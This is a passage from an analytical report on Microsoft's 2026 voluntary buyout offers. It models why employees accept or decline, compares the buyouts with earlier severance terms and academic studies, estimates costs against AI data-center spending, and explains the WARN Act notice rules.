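Without such a right, an organization head has to accept the risk that some teams will lose several people, which the company-wide forecast does not show. Suppose the 60,000 eligible employees work in 3,000 teams of 20, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of accepting. The average team would lose one person, but about 225 teams would lose three or more. Actual departures could be more concentrated, since people on an unhappy team may all want to leave, and one resignation can encourage another.

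A large group can usually cover a few unexpected departures, but a small group of quantum physicists may struggle to replace even one person. The head of such a group could reasonably keep it out of the offer while still wanting some of its members to leave. Dismissing them individually would be slower and less pleasant, but it would not give the group's most valuable researcher an incentive to go.

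### Do the exclusions show whom Microsoft wants to keep?

John describes the exclusions as "a rough map of where Microsoft wants to hold on to people". On this reading, the company is protecting the teams that run its data centers, sell to businesses and keep customers secure. Organization heads chose whether to take part, so the exclusions may reflect their priorities.

Data centers and security fit this pattern well. Millward reports that Microsoft expects $175 billion of capital spending in 2026. Much of this money pays for data centers, which Microsoft needs people to build and operate. In May 2024, after serious breaches of Microsoft's own systems, Nadella told employees to put security above everything else. Encouraging experienced security staff to leave two years later would seem inconsistent with that instruction.

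Several of the participating groups fit too. Xbox has had repeated layoffs, and general administration, the category in Microsoft's annual report that includes finance and human resources, has shrunk since 2022. Windows is a mature business. Microsoft could have good reasons to accept some departures in each of these areas.

The inclusion of Copilot and CoreAI is harder to explain, because AI products are central to Microsoft's plans. John notes that it prevents a simple division into AI winners and losers. But an organization head may want different people rather than fewer. The Microsoft spokesperson told John that the company wanted "engaged talent" to help it innovate and move quickly. If a Copilot engineer has lost interest in the work, Microsoft may prefer to pay that person to leave and hire someone else. Microsoft had already removed people from a part of the business it was expanding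 when it dismissed its ethics and society team in 2023.

The commercial business is a more serious problem for John's reading. Microsoft cut sales jobs in July 2025 and commercial jobs again in July 2026, so it can hardly be trying to keep everyone there. The commercial business's leaders may have stayed out of the October offer because they had just chosen whom to keep and didn't want to lose those people too. But Xbox had even larger cuts in July and is taking part, so a recent layoff doesn't determine whether an organization joins the buyout.

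Some of the apparent pattern may also come from a single decision. In October 2025, Nadella made Judson Althoff chief executive of the commercial business, in charge of sales, marketing and operations. If Althoff still ran all three a year later, sales and marketing may both be absent from the offer because he preferred to choose departures directly. That would be weaker evidence of a company-wide plan than two separate decisions not to take part.

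The map is most convincing for security and data centers, where other evidence supports it. For sales and marketing, the exclusion shows only that Microsoft did not want employees there to decide who would leave with a package. Being excluded gives them little protection from a layoff. Kanchwala reported that Microsoft had not ruled out further layoffs and did not regard the offer as a substitute for them.

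## Why an eligible employee accepts or declines

Eligible employees have a little over six weeks to decide, as Ingham (2026) reported in *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer*. They have to weigh a package of known value against guesses about how long their current job will last and how good the next one would be.

### A model of the choice

A simple model can make the comparison explicit. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate of what anyone at Microsoft stands to gain. It has five quantities:

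- S is the value of the package on offer now.
- O is the value of life outside Microsoft, such as pay from another job or the pleasures of retirement.
- W is the value of keeping the current job.
- p is the chance that Microsoft later lays off an employee who declines.
- L is the severance the employee would then receive.

The employee accepts if

S + O > (1 − p)W + p(L + O)

The left side is the value of taking the package and leaving. The right side is the value of declining, after which the employee either keeps the job, with probability 1 − p, or leaves later with severance, with probability p.

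In October, S and L were about equal because, as Stan reported, the package matched Microsoft's standard severance. Replacing L with S and subtracting p(S + O) from both sides leaves (1 − p)(S + O) > (1 − p)W. For any p below 1, this simplifies to S + O > W, which doesn't depend on p. Fear of a layoff alone therefore gives the employee no reason to accept.

Suppose that, in thousands of dollars, O is 300, W is 400, and S and L are both 80. Accepting is worth 380. Declining is worth 400 if the job lasts and 380 if it doesn't, because a laid-off employee gets the same package. Declining is therefore worth more on average at any p below 1, so the employee should decline unless a layoff is certain.

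The result changes if Microsoft pays more now than it would in a later layoff. With S at 95 and L still at 80, accepting is worth 395 and declining is worth 400 − 20p, so the employee should accept if p, the probability of being laid off later, exceeds 0.25.

### When the fear of a layoff matters

Fear of a layoff can lead an employee to accept a buyout that is no better than severance if they expect to be worse off after being laid off than after accepting the buyout.

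An employee might accept because later severance could be smaller. Microsoft has not announced a cut, but it offered more than standard severance in the spring and only the standard amount in October, so a nervous employee might expect the next package to be smaller still. Finding work could also be harder after a layoff, because a programmer laid off with thousands of colleagues has to compete with them for vacancies, and some employers may see the layoff as a bad sign. In the model, this makes O lower after a layoff than after a buyout.

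| Case | S | L | O after a buyout | O after a layoff | Accept if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same package now and later | 80 | 80 | 300 | 300 | No p below 1 |
| Better package now | 95 | 80 | 300 | 300 | 0.25 |
| Smaller severance later | 80 | 60 | 300 | 300 | 0.50 |
| Worse job market later | 80 | 80 | 300 | 270 | 0.40 |
| Smaller severance and worse job market | 80 | 60 | 300 | 270 | 0.29 |

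Most Microsoft employees probably have a p below these thresholds. In 2025, the company cut jobs equal to about 6.6 percent of its workforce. At that rate, an average employee would have roughly a 19 percent chance of losing their job over three years. Xbox staff could reasonably expect a higher risk, since two-thirds of the July 2026 cuts were in their division.

Fear affects people more if they were already close to leaving. If W is 385 instead of 400, the threshold in the last row of the table falls from 0.29 to 0.09. An employee who likes the job a little less than a colleague may therefore accept the offer because of a risk that the colleague can ignore.

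Dislike of uncertainty can also make p matter, but ordinary caution about money is not enough. In the original example, an employee who declines ends up with either $400,000 or $380,000, which is never less than the $380,000 from accepting. With p at 0.2, declining is worth $396,000 on average, so an employee would accept only if avoiding months of anxiety were worth more than $16,000 to them.

Uncertainty can also discourage people from leaving, because an employee without another job lined up doesn't know what O will be. *More than 90,000 tech workers have been laid off this year* (Munis, 2026) quotes the employment lawyer Moran, who points out that employees can use the waiting period to look for work before they decide. Someone with a signed job offer by early December has a much easier choice than someone still applying.

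The chance of a layoff, p, probably mattered a great deal in the US government's 2025 deferred resignation program. According to *Agency Workforce Changes*, a report by the federal audit agency GAO, employees kept their full salary and benefits while on leave, so someone who accepted in February could receive more than seven months' pay. A federal employee with five years of service would typically receive about five weeks' pay as severance after a layoff, so for many people the exit offer, S, was worth several times the layoff severance, L. Other pressures also led people to accept, but an employee who expected a layoff had a clear financial reason to do so.

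Microsoft's October terms give employees no such reason, and the model leaves out some factors that make declining even more attractive. An employee who stays until a layoff in July 2027 earns another six months of salary and might find another job inside Microsoft, as 500 people did in July 2026. People who accept the buyout can't return to Microsoft for two years, according to a US financial planning firm that Ingham cites. This lowers O for anyone who hopes to come back, especially around Seattle, where Microsoft is one of the largest employers.

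### The spring and October offers compared

When S equals L, the employee accepts if the package S is greater than W − O, the amount by which keeping the job is worth more than leaving it. In the example, that gap is 100, so the employee declines a package of 80. The spring and October offers differed in both the package and the typical gap.

The spring package was worth more than a layoff would have paid. Kanchwala reports that the October offer lacks the spring program's extended healthcare. That benefit was especially valuable to Americans in their fifties and early sixties, who are usually too young for Medicare, the public health insurance that starts at 65. In the model, the spring offer resembles the case with S at 95 and L at 80, where fear of a layoff could make the package more appealing.

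The gap between W and O was probably smaller in the spring as well. A 60-year-old who planned to retire at 62 would give up only two years of Microsoft pay by leaving and would gain two years of retirement. For a 35-year-old, W may include decades of raises and promotions, while O depends on finding another employer that pays as well.

An older employee with a gap of 60 accepts a package of either 80 or 95. A younger employee with a gap of 100 declines 80 whatever the layoff risk p, and accepts 95 only if p exceeds 0.25. With no risk of a layoff, the better package changes the decision only for employees whose gap is between 80 and 95. Most of the difference in uptake between the two offers could therefore come from who was eligible, even if the spring terms had been no better.

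The economist John Pencavel's research on professors gives a rough idea of how much the terms of a buyout affect whether people accept it. During a budget crisis in the early 1990s, the University of California made three rounds of buyout offers to its older and longer-serving employees. Pencavel's *The Response of Employees to Severance Incentives* (2001) estimates that a faculty member offered 10 percent more severance was 7 to 8 percent more likely to leave.

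At that rate, a 10 percent larger package would raise uptake from 4 percent to about 4.3 percent. Raising it to 30 percent through money alone would require a package more than ten times as large. This calculation applies the estimate to packages far larger than those Pencavel studied, but it suggests that extended healthcare alone can't explain why so many more people were expected to leave in the spring.

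Professors are an unusual comparison because tenure protected most of them from layoffs. Their p was therefore close to zero, and their decisions depended mainly on the package and on how much they wanted to stay. Leaving could also mean giving up less. In *Faculty Retirement Incentives by Colleges and Universities*, Pencavel (2004) notes that some professors returned to work at the university they had just retired from, and that being able to keep an office or laboratory could make retirement more attractive. Microsoft's reported rehiring rule prevents that kind of partial exit.

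Pencavel warns that buyouts are hard to forecast when employees think low acceptance might lead to a more generous offer later. In the model, this hope raises W, since only people who stay can receive the next offer. The "one-time" label on the spring program gave eligible employees a reason not to wait. Now that a second offer has followed in October, they may doubt that it is the last. But the second offer was less generous than the first, so waiting is unlikely to bring a better one.

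### Do the best people leave first?

An employer that lets people decide whether to leave cannot be sure that the ones it would have chosen will go. The main worry is adverse selection, a term economists borrowed from insurance, where people who expect to make claims are the most eager to buy a policy. In a buyout, the best employees may have the best outside offers and so be the first to accept.

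The decision depends on the gap between O and W, so a good outside offer alone is not enough to make someone leave. A strong engineer may have a high O but also a high W, because Microsoft pays that engineer well and offers interesting work. The table applies the model to four invented employees, with S and L both at 80 and all amounts in thousands of dollars.

| Employee | O | W | W − O | Decision |
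|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong engineer, well paid | 500 | 620 | 120 | Decline |
| Strong engineer, underpaid | 500 | 560 | 60 | Accept |
| Average engineer, content | 300 | 400 | 100 | Decline |
| Average engineer, disengaged | 300 | 360 | 60 | Accept |

Adverse selection is therefore most likely where Microsoft pays its best people less than they could earn elsewhere. This could easily happen in AI, where competitors may raise their offers to specialists faster than Microsoft can adjust salaries through its annual pay review. If it does, including the Copilot and CoreAI teams would be the riskiest part of the October offer.

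Unvested stock normally gives employees a reason to stay, but a package that lets vesting continue for a time weakens that reason. Severance also rises with service, so among otherwise similar employees, the offer is more attractive to those who have been at Microsoft longest. The company may then lose people who know its older systems well, even if they are not its highest-rated engineers.

Self-selection can also work in the employer's favor. Employees who are disengaged or doubt they can meet expectations have less to lose by leaving. Others would have left anyway, so the buyout does not cause the loss of their skills.

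An employer can try to influence who accepts. When Google offered buyouts in 2025, senior vice president Nick Fox told staff who were performing well and excited about their work, "I really (really!) hope you don't take this". According to Munis, he suggested the offer to people who felt out of step with the strategy or were struggling to meet their role's expectations. Microsoft was less direct. According to John, Amy Hood wrote that few people would leave, given the "growth opportunities" at the company. Her comment gave ambitious employees a reason to stay, but it was not a request to anyone in particular.

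Fox's appeal could make accepting look like an admission of poor performance. Good employees who wanted to leave might decline for that reason, and so might poor performers worried about their reputation. Managers can make a more persuasive case privately. A raise or a promised project increases W for one valued engineer without discouraging anyone else from taking the package.

### Evidence from Illinois schools

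Schools test their students regularly, which gives researchers an unusual chance to measure performance after a large buyout. *Early Retirement Incentives and Student Achievement* (Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim, 2013) studied an early retirement offer to public school teachers in Illinois. In the 1992–93 and 1993–94 school years, teachers aged at least 50 with five years of service could buy five extra years of age and service toward their pensions if they retired immediately. The teacher paid 4 percent of salary for each extra year, and the employer paid 12 percent.

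Many Illinois teachers accepted the offer, and the state's schools lost about 10 percent of their teachers in two years, mostly experienced ones. Among teachers with 30 to 34 years of experience, the share leaving each year rose from 11.1 to 36.7 percent. Some of those who left would have done so later without the offer. After it ended, the departure rate among teachers with at least 25 years of experience fell to less than half its earlier level.

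Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim could not see which teachers had taken the offer, so they compared schools that had many experienced teachers, who were likely to accept, with schools that had fewer. They looked at how test scores changed at each kind of school from before the offer to after it. Their main sample included 54,550 teachers in the third, sixth and eighth grades and covered eight school years. Scores at the two kinds of school had followed similar trends before the offer, which makes the comparison more credible.

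Test scores did not fall. For each additional teacher who had at least 15 years of experience before the offer, a school's average reading score in that grade rose by about 0.01 standard deviations. Math scores rose by 0.003 standard deviations, which is too small to distinguish from zero, but the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a very small average loss.

These results are surprising because the typical retiree had 27 years of experience and the typical replacement had less than three. Earlier research had found that new teachers raised scores less than experienced ones. Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim suspect that the teachers who accepted the offer were less effective than their replacements or than the colleagues who stayed, which would be the opposite of adverse selection.

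The results might also reflect schools' efforts to protect their students by shrinking classes or moving good teachers into the tested grades. Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim found almost no change in the number of students per teacher. Some mid-career teachers moved into tested grades, but more so in the schools the offer affected least. Neither change seems large enough to explain the results, although the data did not include detailed school budgets.

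The study also can't show that weaker teachers were more likely to accept than stronger teachers of the same age. If teachers generally become less effective near retirement, scores might hold steady even when experienced teachers leave at random. Fitzpatrick and Lovenheim cite two studies of pension incentives that found no evidence that better and worse teachers responded differently. The Illinois offer did no visible harm to test scores, but the reason is uncertain.

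### How far the evidence applies to Microsoft

The Illinois study is more relevant to Microsoft's spring program than to the October offer. The Illinois and spring offers both went to older employees with long service, on more generous terms than usual. If the same pattern held at Microsoft, the spring retirements would have done little harm to average performance. The October pool includes people in their twenties and thirties, and those with good job prospects could take the money and join a competitor.

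Experienced people can move to other employers even after accepting a retirement offer. Pencavel cites a survey of older workers by Brown (2000), which found that nearly half of those who accepted temporary retirement offers were in paid work two years later. Some of the people who took Microsoft's spring package may therefore have wanted a new job rather than retirement. Outside job offers are thus relevant to the spring program too, though probably less so than in October.

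Teachers' salaries usually follow a scale based on experience and qualifications, so a school has little freedom to pay its best teachers more. Microsoft can use bonuses and stock to keep its best engineers, which should reduce adverse selection. But rival software companies can offer those engineers large raises, while a teacher nearing retirement is unlikely to get a comparable offer from another school.

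Disengaged employees may not be as ready to leave as Microsoft hopes. *Personnel Reform and the Federal Workforce* (Fenizia and Makridis, 2026) found that engagement and job satisfaction fell among US federal employees during the 2025 personnel reforms, with large effects among Democrats and independents and small ones among Republicans. Yet it found no evidence of partisan differences in departures. The employees who became unhappiest were apparently no more likely to leave, as the model would predict if many of them had no good alternative. The study covered all departures, not just buyouts, so it is only indirect evidence about who accepts an offer.

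Average performance may also be a poor measure of the risk to a software company. A school that loses an excellent third-grade teacher can hire another to teach the same classes, and the loss mainly affects that classroom's students. When an engineer who understands an old, poorly documented part of Windows leaves, several teams that depend on that code may slow down. Microsoft could lose 3,000 people who are, on average, less productive than their colleagues and still have serious trouble replacing a few of them.

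## What leavers receive and what it costs Microsoft

Microsoft describes the October package as equivalent to its standard severance but has not published the amounts. The most specific figures come from one financial planning firm, and they don't fully match what Microsoft paid in its July layoffs.

### The packages compared

The comparison only works for US employees. Microsoft's severance varies by country, and Ingham found no public terms for the UK.

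In January 2023, Nadella promised laid-off employees severance, six months of health care and stock vesting, and 60 days' notice, according to a Forbes article that Sarkari Forms reposted. His memo gave no formula for the severance. Microsoft did not publish the terms of its 2025 layoffs, so the table leaves them out.

The 2026 rounds are better documented. Avier Advisors (2026), a US firm that advises Microsoft employees on their finances, described the spring retirement terms after Microsoft sent out the package documents, and GeekWire saw an internal summary of them. For the July layoffs, Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft's severance package hits up to 39 weeks of base pay*, and People Matters' *Microsoft offers 39 weeks' salary, stock benefits and healthcare to laid-off employees* relay a Business Insider report. Ingham relays the detailed figures for October, which come only from Avier Advisors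 and are in italics in the table.

| | 2023 layoffs | Voluntary Retirement Program, spring 2026 | July 2026 layoffs | Voluntary Exit Offer, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base pay per six months of service | No published formula | One week up to level 64, two weeks at levels 65–67 | Same rates; separate plan from level 68 | Depends on tenure and level; *two weeks* |
| Minimum and maximum | Not published | 8 and 39 weeks | 60 days and 39 weeks | *8 and 39 weeks* |
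| Health cover | Six months | Up to five years, the first at Microsoft's expense | Six months at Microsoft's expense, then up to 12 at the employee's | A fixed period, length not public |
| Stock vesting | Six months | Six months, or 12 after about 24 years' service; longer for some near retirement | Six or 12 months, depending on service | *12 months* |
| Other terms | 60 days' notice | Annual bonus | At least 60 days on the payroll | Career services, *including four months of coaching*; *no rehiring for two years* |

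The July package's total seems to include the 60 days. Avier Advisors says laid-off employees often stay on the payroll for a time without working, which reduces the severance they receive afterward. In 2023, Microsoft gave 60 days' notice in addition to severance. For someone earning $180,000 a year, 60 days' pay is about $29,600.

In April 2025, Business Insider reported that Microsoft had introduced a two-year rehiring bar for employees who left with poor performance ratings. If Avier Advisors is right about October, a highly rated engineer who takes the buyout faces the same restriction. GeekWire found no apparent limits on what people could do after taking the spring package, including working elsewhere.

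### Does the rate vary by level?

According to Avier Advisors, October leavers get two weeks of base pay for every six months of service. In the spring and in July, Microsoft paid that rate only at levels 65 to 67, and employees at level 64 and below got half as much. A Seattle Times article reposted by ArcaMax describes level 64 as a senior position, so the lower rate applied to a wide range of staff.

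The October rate probably varies by level too. Microsoft told GeekWire that base pay in the offer depends on both tenure and level, as Stan reported. If everyone received two weeks, an engineer at level 63 could get twice as much for volunteering in October as for being laid off in July, and it would be hard for Microsoft to call the packages equivalent. Avier Advisors may have been describing the terms for its more senior clients. Microsoft could also have raised its standard severance after July, but nobody has reported such a change.

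The terms for levels 68 to 70 are less certain. Microsoft put these employees on a separate plan in July. If the October offer follows standard severance, their packages may not use the published formula.

### Cash on a $180,000 salary

An employee with a base salary of $180,000 earns about $3,460 a week. At two weeks' pay per six months of service, that employee would get 16 weeks' pay, or about $55,400, after four years. Ten years would give 40 weeks, which the cap reduces to 39, or $135,000. At one week per six months, the same employee would get about $27,700 after four years and $69,200 after ten.

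| Years of service | One week per six months | Two weeks per six months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $27,700 (minimum) | $27,700 (minimum) |
| 4 | $27,700 | $55,400 |
| 10 | $69,200 | $135,000 (maximum) |
| 20 | $135,000 (maximum) | $135,000 (maximum) |

The minimum makes the offer relatively generous to recent hires. Someone with one year of service gets eight weeks' pay instead of the two or four weeks the formula alone would give. Because of the cap, service beyond ten years adds nothing at the higher rate. *Older tech workers are tapping out early*, an article in The Spokesman-Review (2026), describes a 55-year-old software engineer who had spent almost three decades at Microsoft and had not planned to retire. The spring program offered him nine months' pay, the same number of weeks as a colleague at level 65 with ten years' service would get.

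The Forbes article also gives an older standard formula of 12 weeks' pay plus two weeks for every year of employment, although tenure and level could change the amount. Under that formula, the four-year employee would have received 20 weeks' pay, or about $69,200. At the lower 2026 rate, an employee with between four and 19 years of service gets 12 weeks less than under the old formula. At the higher rate, the 2026 terms are better for employees with between about six and 13 years of service. The article doesn't date the old formula, so it is unclear when Microsoft's severance changed, but the formula suggests that many employees at level 64 and below would once have received more.

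Microsoft's July package pays up to 39 weeks, more than Salesforce, which pays between nine and 30, or Oracle, which caps its severance at 26. Tilo calls the package more generous than those of other large companies, but that is not true of Meta. According to People Matters, Meta recently gave laid-off US employees 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service. After four years that is 24 weeks, three times what Microsoft pays someone at level 64 or below. After ten years it is 36 weeks, compared with 20 or 39 at Microsoft.

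Severance is taxable income, and how leavers withdraw their retirement savings can also change how much money they keep. *Satya Nadella's Microsoft Offered 60,000 Employees a Buyout* (Liverance, 2026) gives the example of a 57-year-old who needs $5,000 a month for 18 months. Because she left her job after turning 55, she can withdraw that $90,000 from Microsoft's 401(k) retirement plan without the usual 10 percent penalty. If she first moves the account into an individual retirement account, she loses the exemption and owes a $9,000 penalty. The same rule applies after a layoff.

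### Stock and health cover

For many engineers, the vesting period may matter as much as the cash. Suppose the employee with four years' service has $60,000 of stock due to vest each year. On the terms Avier Advisors reports for October, that employee would receive $55,400 in cash and $60,000 in stock, a total of $115,400. On the July terms for level 64 and below, with the shorter vesting period, the employee would receive $27,700 in cash and $30,000 in stock, a total of $57,700. Eligible employees can see which terms apply in their individual offers, but outsiders can't.

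Microsoft's spring buyout was more generous overall because of its health cover, but most employees with fewer than 24 years' service got only six months of stock vesting. If everyone gets 12 months under the October offer, an employee with a lot of unvested stock and no need for extended health cover could be better off under it.

Under an existing Microsoft rule, employees who leave at 55 or older with at least 15 years of continuous service keep most of their unvested stock, which vests on its original schedule. The spring program extended this to people within a year of qualifying, according to Avier Advisors. Someone aged 54 with 20 years' service could therefore keep several years' worth of stock that they would have lost in an ordinary resignation.

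Health cover is the clearest loss in October compared with the spring. The US federal law COBRA generally lets people stay on a former employer's health plan for 18 months if they pay the full premium. Under the spring program, Microsoft paid that premium for a year. Leavers could then buy the same cover until July 2031, unless they became eligible for Medicare first. In layoffs, Microsoft has typically paid the premium for up to six months, according to Avier Advisors.

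The health research group KFF put the average premium for employer family cover at about $27,000 a year in 2025. At that price, the spring program's extra six months of free cover were worth about $13,500. The right to stay on the plan for years afterward is harder to value, since leavers had to pay for it. It would be worth most to someone aged about 60 with a sick spouse and doctors they wanted to keep. A similar benefit would usually be worth much less in the UK and Canada, where public systems provide most medical care.

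### What Microsoft has set aside

When a company announces large job cuts, it usually records a restructuring charge, an expense that covers severance and sometimes other reorganization costs. Headlines tend to give the total, which can be much larger than what employees receive.

In July 2014, Microsoft expected to record charges of $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion over the next four quarters. Of this, $750 million to $800 million was for severance and related benefits. The other $350 million to $800 million was for assets, such as property and equipment that would lose value when Microsoft closed phone operations. In January 2023, the company announced a $1.2 billion charge, including $800 million for severance. The rest covered changes to its hardware range and the cost of giving up office space.

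Amy Hood expected the spring retirement program to result in a $900 million charge. Microsoft did not publicly say how much of that was cash and how much was stock and health cover. The company's July results showed that the actual charge was lower.

| Round | Announced charge | Part for severance | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2014, layoff | $1.1–1.6 billion | $750–800 million | 18,000 | $42,000–44,000 |
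| January 2023, layoff | $1.2 billion | $800 million | 10,000 | $80,000 |
| Spring 2026, Voluntary Retirement Program | $900 million | Not separated | 2,600–3,000 | At most $300,000–346,000 |

The last column divides the severance part of each charge by the number of people, except for the spring program, where it divides the whole charge. The 2014 figure is low partly because the cuts included thousands of factory workers, many of them in countries with much lower wages than the US. Prices and salaries have also risen since then.

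Cash alone can't explain the high figure for the spring. Pay was capped at 39 weeks, so an employee would need a base salary of $400,000 to receive $300,000, and few people at level 67 or below earn that much in base pay. Microsoft must have expected either large costs for stock and health cover or more acceptances than it got. If it had planned for half of the eligible pool to accept, for example, the charge would have been about $206,000 per acceptance.

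Accounting rules also treat layoffs and buyouts differently. A company can generally record standard severance for a layoff once the cuts are probable and it can estimate their cost. Microsoft recorded the 2023 charge in the quarter that ended on 31 December 2022, before it had told employees about the layoffs. The cost of a special buyout offer is normally recorded when people accept it, so Microsoft expected the spring charge in the quarter when eligible employees had to decide.

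Microsoft does not appear to have reported a charge for the October offer. Its *FY27 Q1* earnings release came out on 28 October, two days after the offer, but the results cover the quarter ended 30 September. The cost will probably fall in the quarter ending 31 December, which Microsoft normally reports on in late January.

If 3,000 people accept and the average package costs Microsoft between $100,000 and $200,000, the total would be roughly $300 million to $600 million. Those averages are assumptions, chosen to fall between the per-person costs of the 2023 layoffs and the spring program. Packages would probably cost less for employees in India and more for senior staff in the US. Microsoft's operating income in the September quarter was $45.9 billion, so even the higher estimate would be little more than 1 percent of that.

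### Pay savings and data center spending

Suppose an employee who leaves costs Microsoft $250,000 a year in salary, bonus, stock and benefits, and the package costs $150,000. Microsoft would recover the cost of the package in about seven months if it left the job unfilled, but would save nothing if it refilled the job at the same pay. If a third of those who accepted would have resigned anyway, the cost of each departure the offer caused would rise to $225,000 and the payback period to about 11 months.

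If 3,000 employees left and Microsoft replaced none of them, it would save $750 million a year. Microsoft spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in the financial year that ended in June 2026, up from $64.6 billion a year earlier, according to Ingham. Much of this went into data centers for AI. The saving would equal about 0.6 percent of the 2026 total.

The increase alone was $51.3 billion. If each job cut saved $250,000, Microsoft would have to eliminate about 205,000 positions to cover it, more than nine-tenths of its workforce. *Microsoft's AI workforce reset targets 27% of global staff in new buyout*, by Randall (2026), describes the company's capital spending as "funded in part by reducing legacy workforce costs", but that part can only be very small. At that rate, even the fall of 5,000 in headcount over the financial year would save about $1.25 billion, or about 1 percent of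 what Microsoft spent on property and equipment.

Spending is still rising. Ingham reports that Hood said it would exceed $50 billion in the final quarter of 2026. Published full-year forecasts range from $145 billion in Randall's article to $190 billion in People Matters' article. They are not directly comparable with the $115.9 billion, because they cover different periods and Microsoft's forecasts usually include some leased data centers which that figure leaves out.

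Capital spending is also the wrong figure to use for judging the effect on profit. A company deducts most pay as employees earn it, but it spreads the cost of a server over the years it expects to use it, as depreciation. If Microsoft spread the $115.9 billion evenly over six years, the annual expense would be about $19.3 billion, and a saving of $750 million would offset almost 4 percent of it. That is still small, but it is about six times the saving's share of the full $115.9 billion.

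### The dispute over AI as the motive

Like KeyBanc's analysts, others treat the October offer as a way to protect profits. Bramwell (2026) wrote in *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to 60K Employees, But Expects Low Uptake* that Microsoft was trying to control labor costs while avoiding layoffs. OPB described the offer as an effort to reduce headcount further.

A Microsoft spokesperson denied that AI was driving the buyouts, and according to Kanchwala, the company has also said that the offer does not mean it needs fewer people. At the DealBook Summit on 18 November, Nadella said the aim was to make sure that "everyone felt like they had agency in making choices", Liverance reports.

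The spokesperson's and KeyBanc's claims may be compatible. If "AI is driving the buyouts" means that software will do the work of the people who leave, Microsoft can deny it and still be under pressure to save money because it is spending so much on data centers. KeyBanc's argument depends only on that pressure. Coleman drew a similar distinction in the July layoff memo.

KeyBanc supported its case by saying that revenue per employee rose from $1.1 million to $1.5 million in the last financial year, Millward reported. That increase looks too large. Microsoft's revenue grew by 18 percent and its workforce shrank by about 2 percent, so revenue per employee should have risen by about a fifth, from around $1.24 million. Even an accurate figure wouldn't show that AI made employees more productive, because renting out more data center capacity raises revenue without requiring many more staff.

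Microsoft's margins were not falling when it made the offer. In the September quarter, revenue rose by 19 percent and operating income by 21 percent, which raised the operating margin from about 49 percent to almost 50. KeyBanc's concern makes more sense for later years, when depreciation on the new data centers will reduce profit more. But savings of $750 million a year would add only about 0.2 percentage points to the margin, and Microsoft would save less if it refilled some of the jobs.

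The offer is also oddly designed for a cost-cutting program. Microsoft expected fewer than 5 percent of eligible employees to accept, let organization heads exclude their teams, and paid no more than standard severance. A company that urgently needed savings could have offered better terms or made more layoffs like July's. But standard terms are cheap, and a small reduction can still be useful alongside layoffs and slower hiring.

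KeyBanc's explanation is therefore more convincing for Microsoft's overall workforce policy than for the October offer alone. Microsoft's hiring over the next year would be better evidence. If it leaves most of the vacated jobs empty, cost was probably an important reason for the offer. If it refills them with people who have different skills, its own explanation that it wants the right talent in the right places will be more plausible, although AI may still be the reason it needs those skills.

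## Notice, deadlines and legal claims

When Microsoft lays off 500 or more people at its US headquarters, federal law generally requires it to warn them 60 days in advance. The law does not count voluntary departures, so a buyout of the same size requires no notice. A buyout can also prevent some of the lawsuits that follow layoffs, as long as employees have a real choice and enough time to make it.

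### The 60-day notice rule

The rule comes from the federal *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* of 1988, which covers businesses with at least 100 full-time employees. An employer must give written notice to the affected employees or their union, to the state and to local government. The duty applies when at least 500 people at one site lose their jobs within 30 days, or at least 50 if they make up at least a third of the site's staff. If the employer closes a site or a distinct unit within it, 50 job losses are enough.

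The thresholds apply to each site rather than to the whole company. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification* (1989) allows a group of neighboring buildings to count as one site, so many of Microsoft's Redmond offices may belong together. Separate cuts at the same site within 90 days count together unless the employer shows that they had different causes, so an employer can't easily avoid the rule by splitting a layoff into smaller ones.

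An employer that gives no notice owes each worker up to 60 days' pay and benefits. For 500 people earning $180,000 a year, the pay alone would come to about $15 million. In January 2023, Nadella promised US employees notice "regardless of whether such notice is legally required", so Microsoft did not have to work out which sites had crossed a threshold.

The Act counts only "employment losses", which exclude voluntary departures, retirements and dismissals for cause. If Microsoft laid off 450 people in Redmond and another 100 accepted a buyout, only the 450 would count, and the layoff would stay below the federal threshold of 500.

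Relying on volunteers to stay below a threshold is risky because the employer must decide whether to give notice before it knows how many people will accept. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act (WARN)* (1989) gives the example of an employer that offers early retirement to all 55 people in a unit it plans to close. If six accept, only 49 lose their jobs and the employer need not give notice. If five accept, an employer that gave no notice could owe 60 days' pay and benefits to 50 people. The department advised employers to notify all 55 people unless they were certain that the Act would not apply.

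Washington state's notice law, in force since 27 July 2025, makes this calculation less important for Microsoft. It covers employers with at least 50 employees in the state and requires 60 days' notice when 50 or more lose their jobs in a mass layoff within 30 days, even at different sites. A cut of 200 people in Redmond would fall below the federal threshold but require notice under state law. The state law also excludes voluntary departures, but these would rarely bring a Microsoft layoff in Washington below 50.

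The law also generally bars employers from including someone on paid family or medical leave in a mass layoff. Microsoft announced its May and July 2025 layoffs before the law took effect, so the July 2026 round was the first large one announced under it.

### When a departure under pressure counts

Courts have disagreed about how much pressure makes a departure involuntary. In November 2008, the delivery company DHL announced that it would stop domestic US shipping the following January. According to the federal appeals court's opinion in *John Ellis, et al v. DHL Express, Incorporated, et al* (Tinder, 2011), this effectively ended the work of five of DHL's six Chicago-area facilities. DHL and the union agreed on severance for workers who resigned and signed a release of claims, a promise not to sue. Workers who refused received no severance but kept their seniority and their rights to be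 recalled to work and to sue, according to Morgan Lewis' *Confusion Over Voluntary Departures When Evaluating WARN Notice Requirements*.

Hundreds of DHL workers accepted the offers, and the court ruled that they had left voluntarily. It acknowledged that former employees had described "a difficult decision that had to be made quickly" (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2011). Some had only a couple of days to decide. But Vigilant's *WARN Act* (2011), an employment-law blog post, notes that DHL had described the offers accurately, managers had not pressured anyone to sign, and workers had seven days to change their minds.

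The Ninth Circuit, another appeals court, took a stricter view that same month. *Are You Sure That Departure Is Voluntary?* (Torcello, 2011) describes how Gee West, a Seattle car dealership with about 150 employees, tried to sell itself after heavy losses. When it announced that it would close, many employees stopped coming to work before the final day. The court held that people who leave because their employer is closing have generally not left voluntarily. Vigilant doubted that the Ninth Circuit would have agreed with the DHL decision. An important difference is that DHL's workers signed agreements in return for severance, while Gee West's left without doing so.

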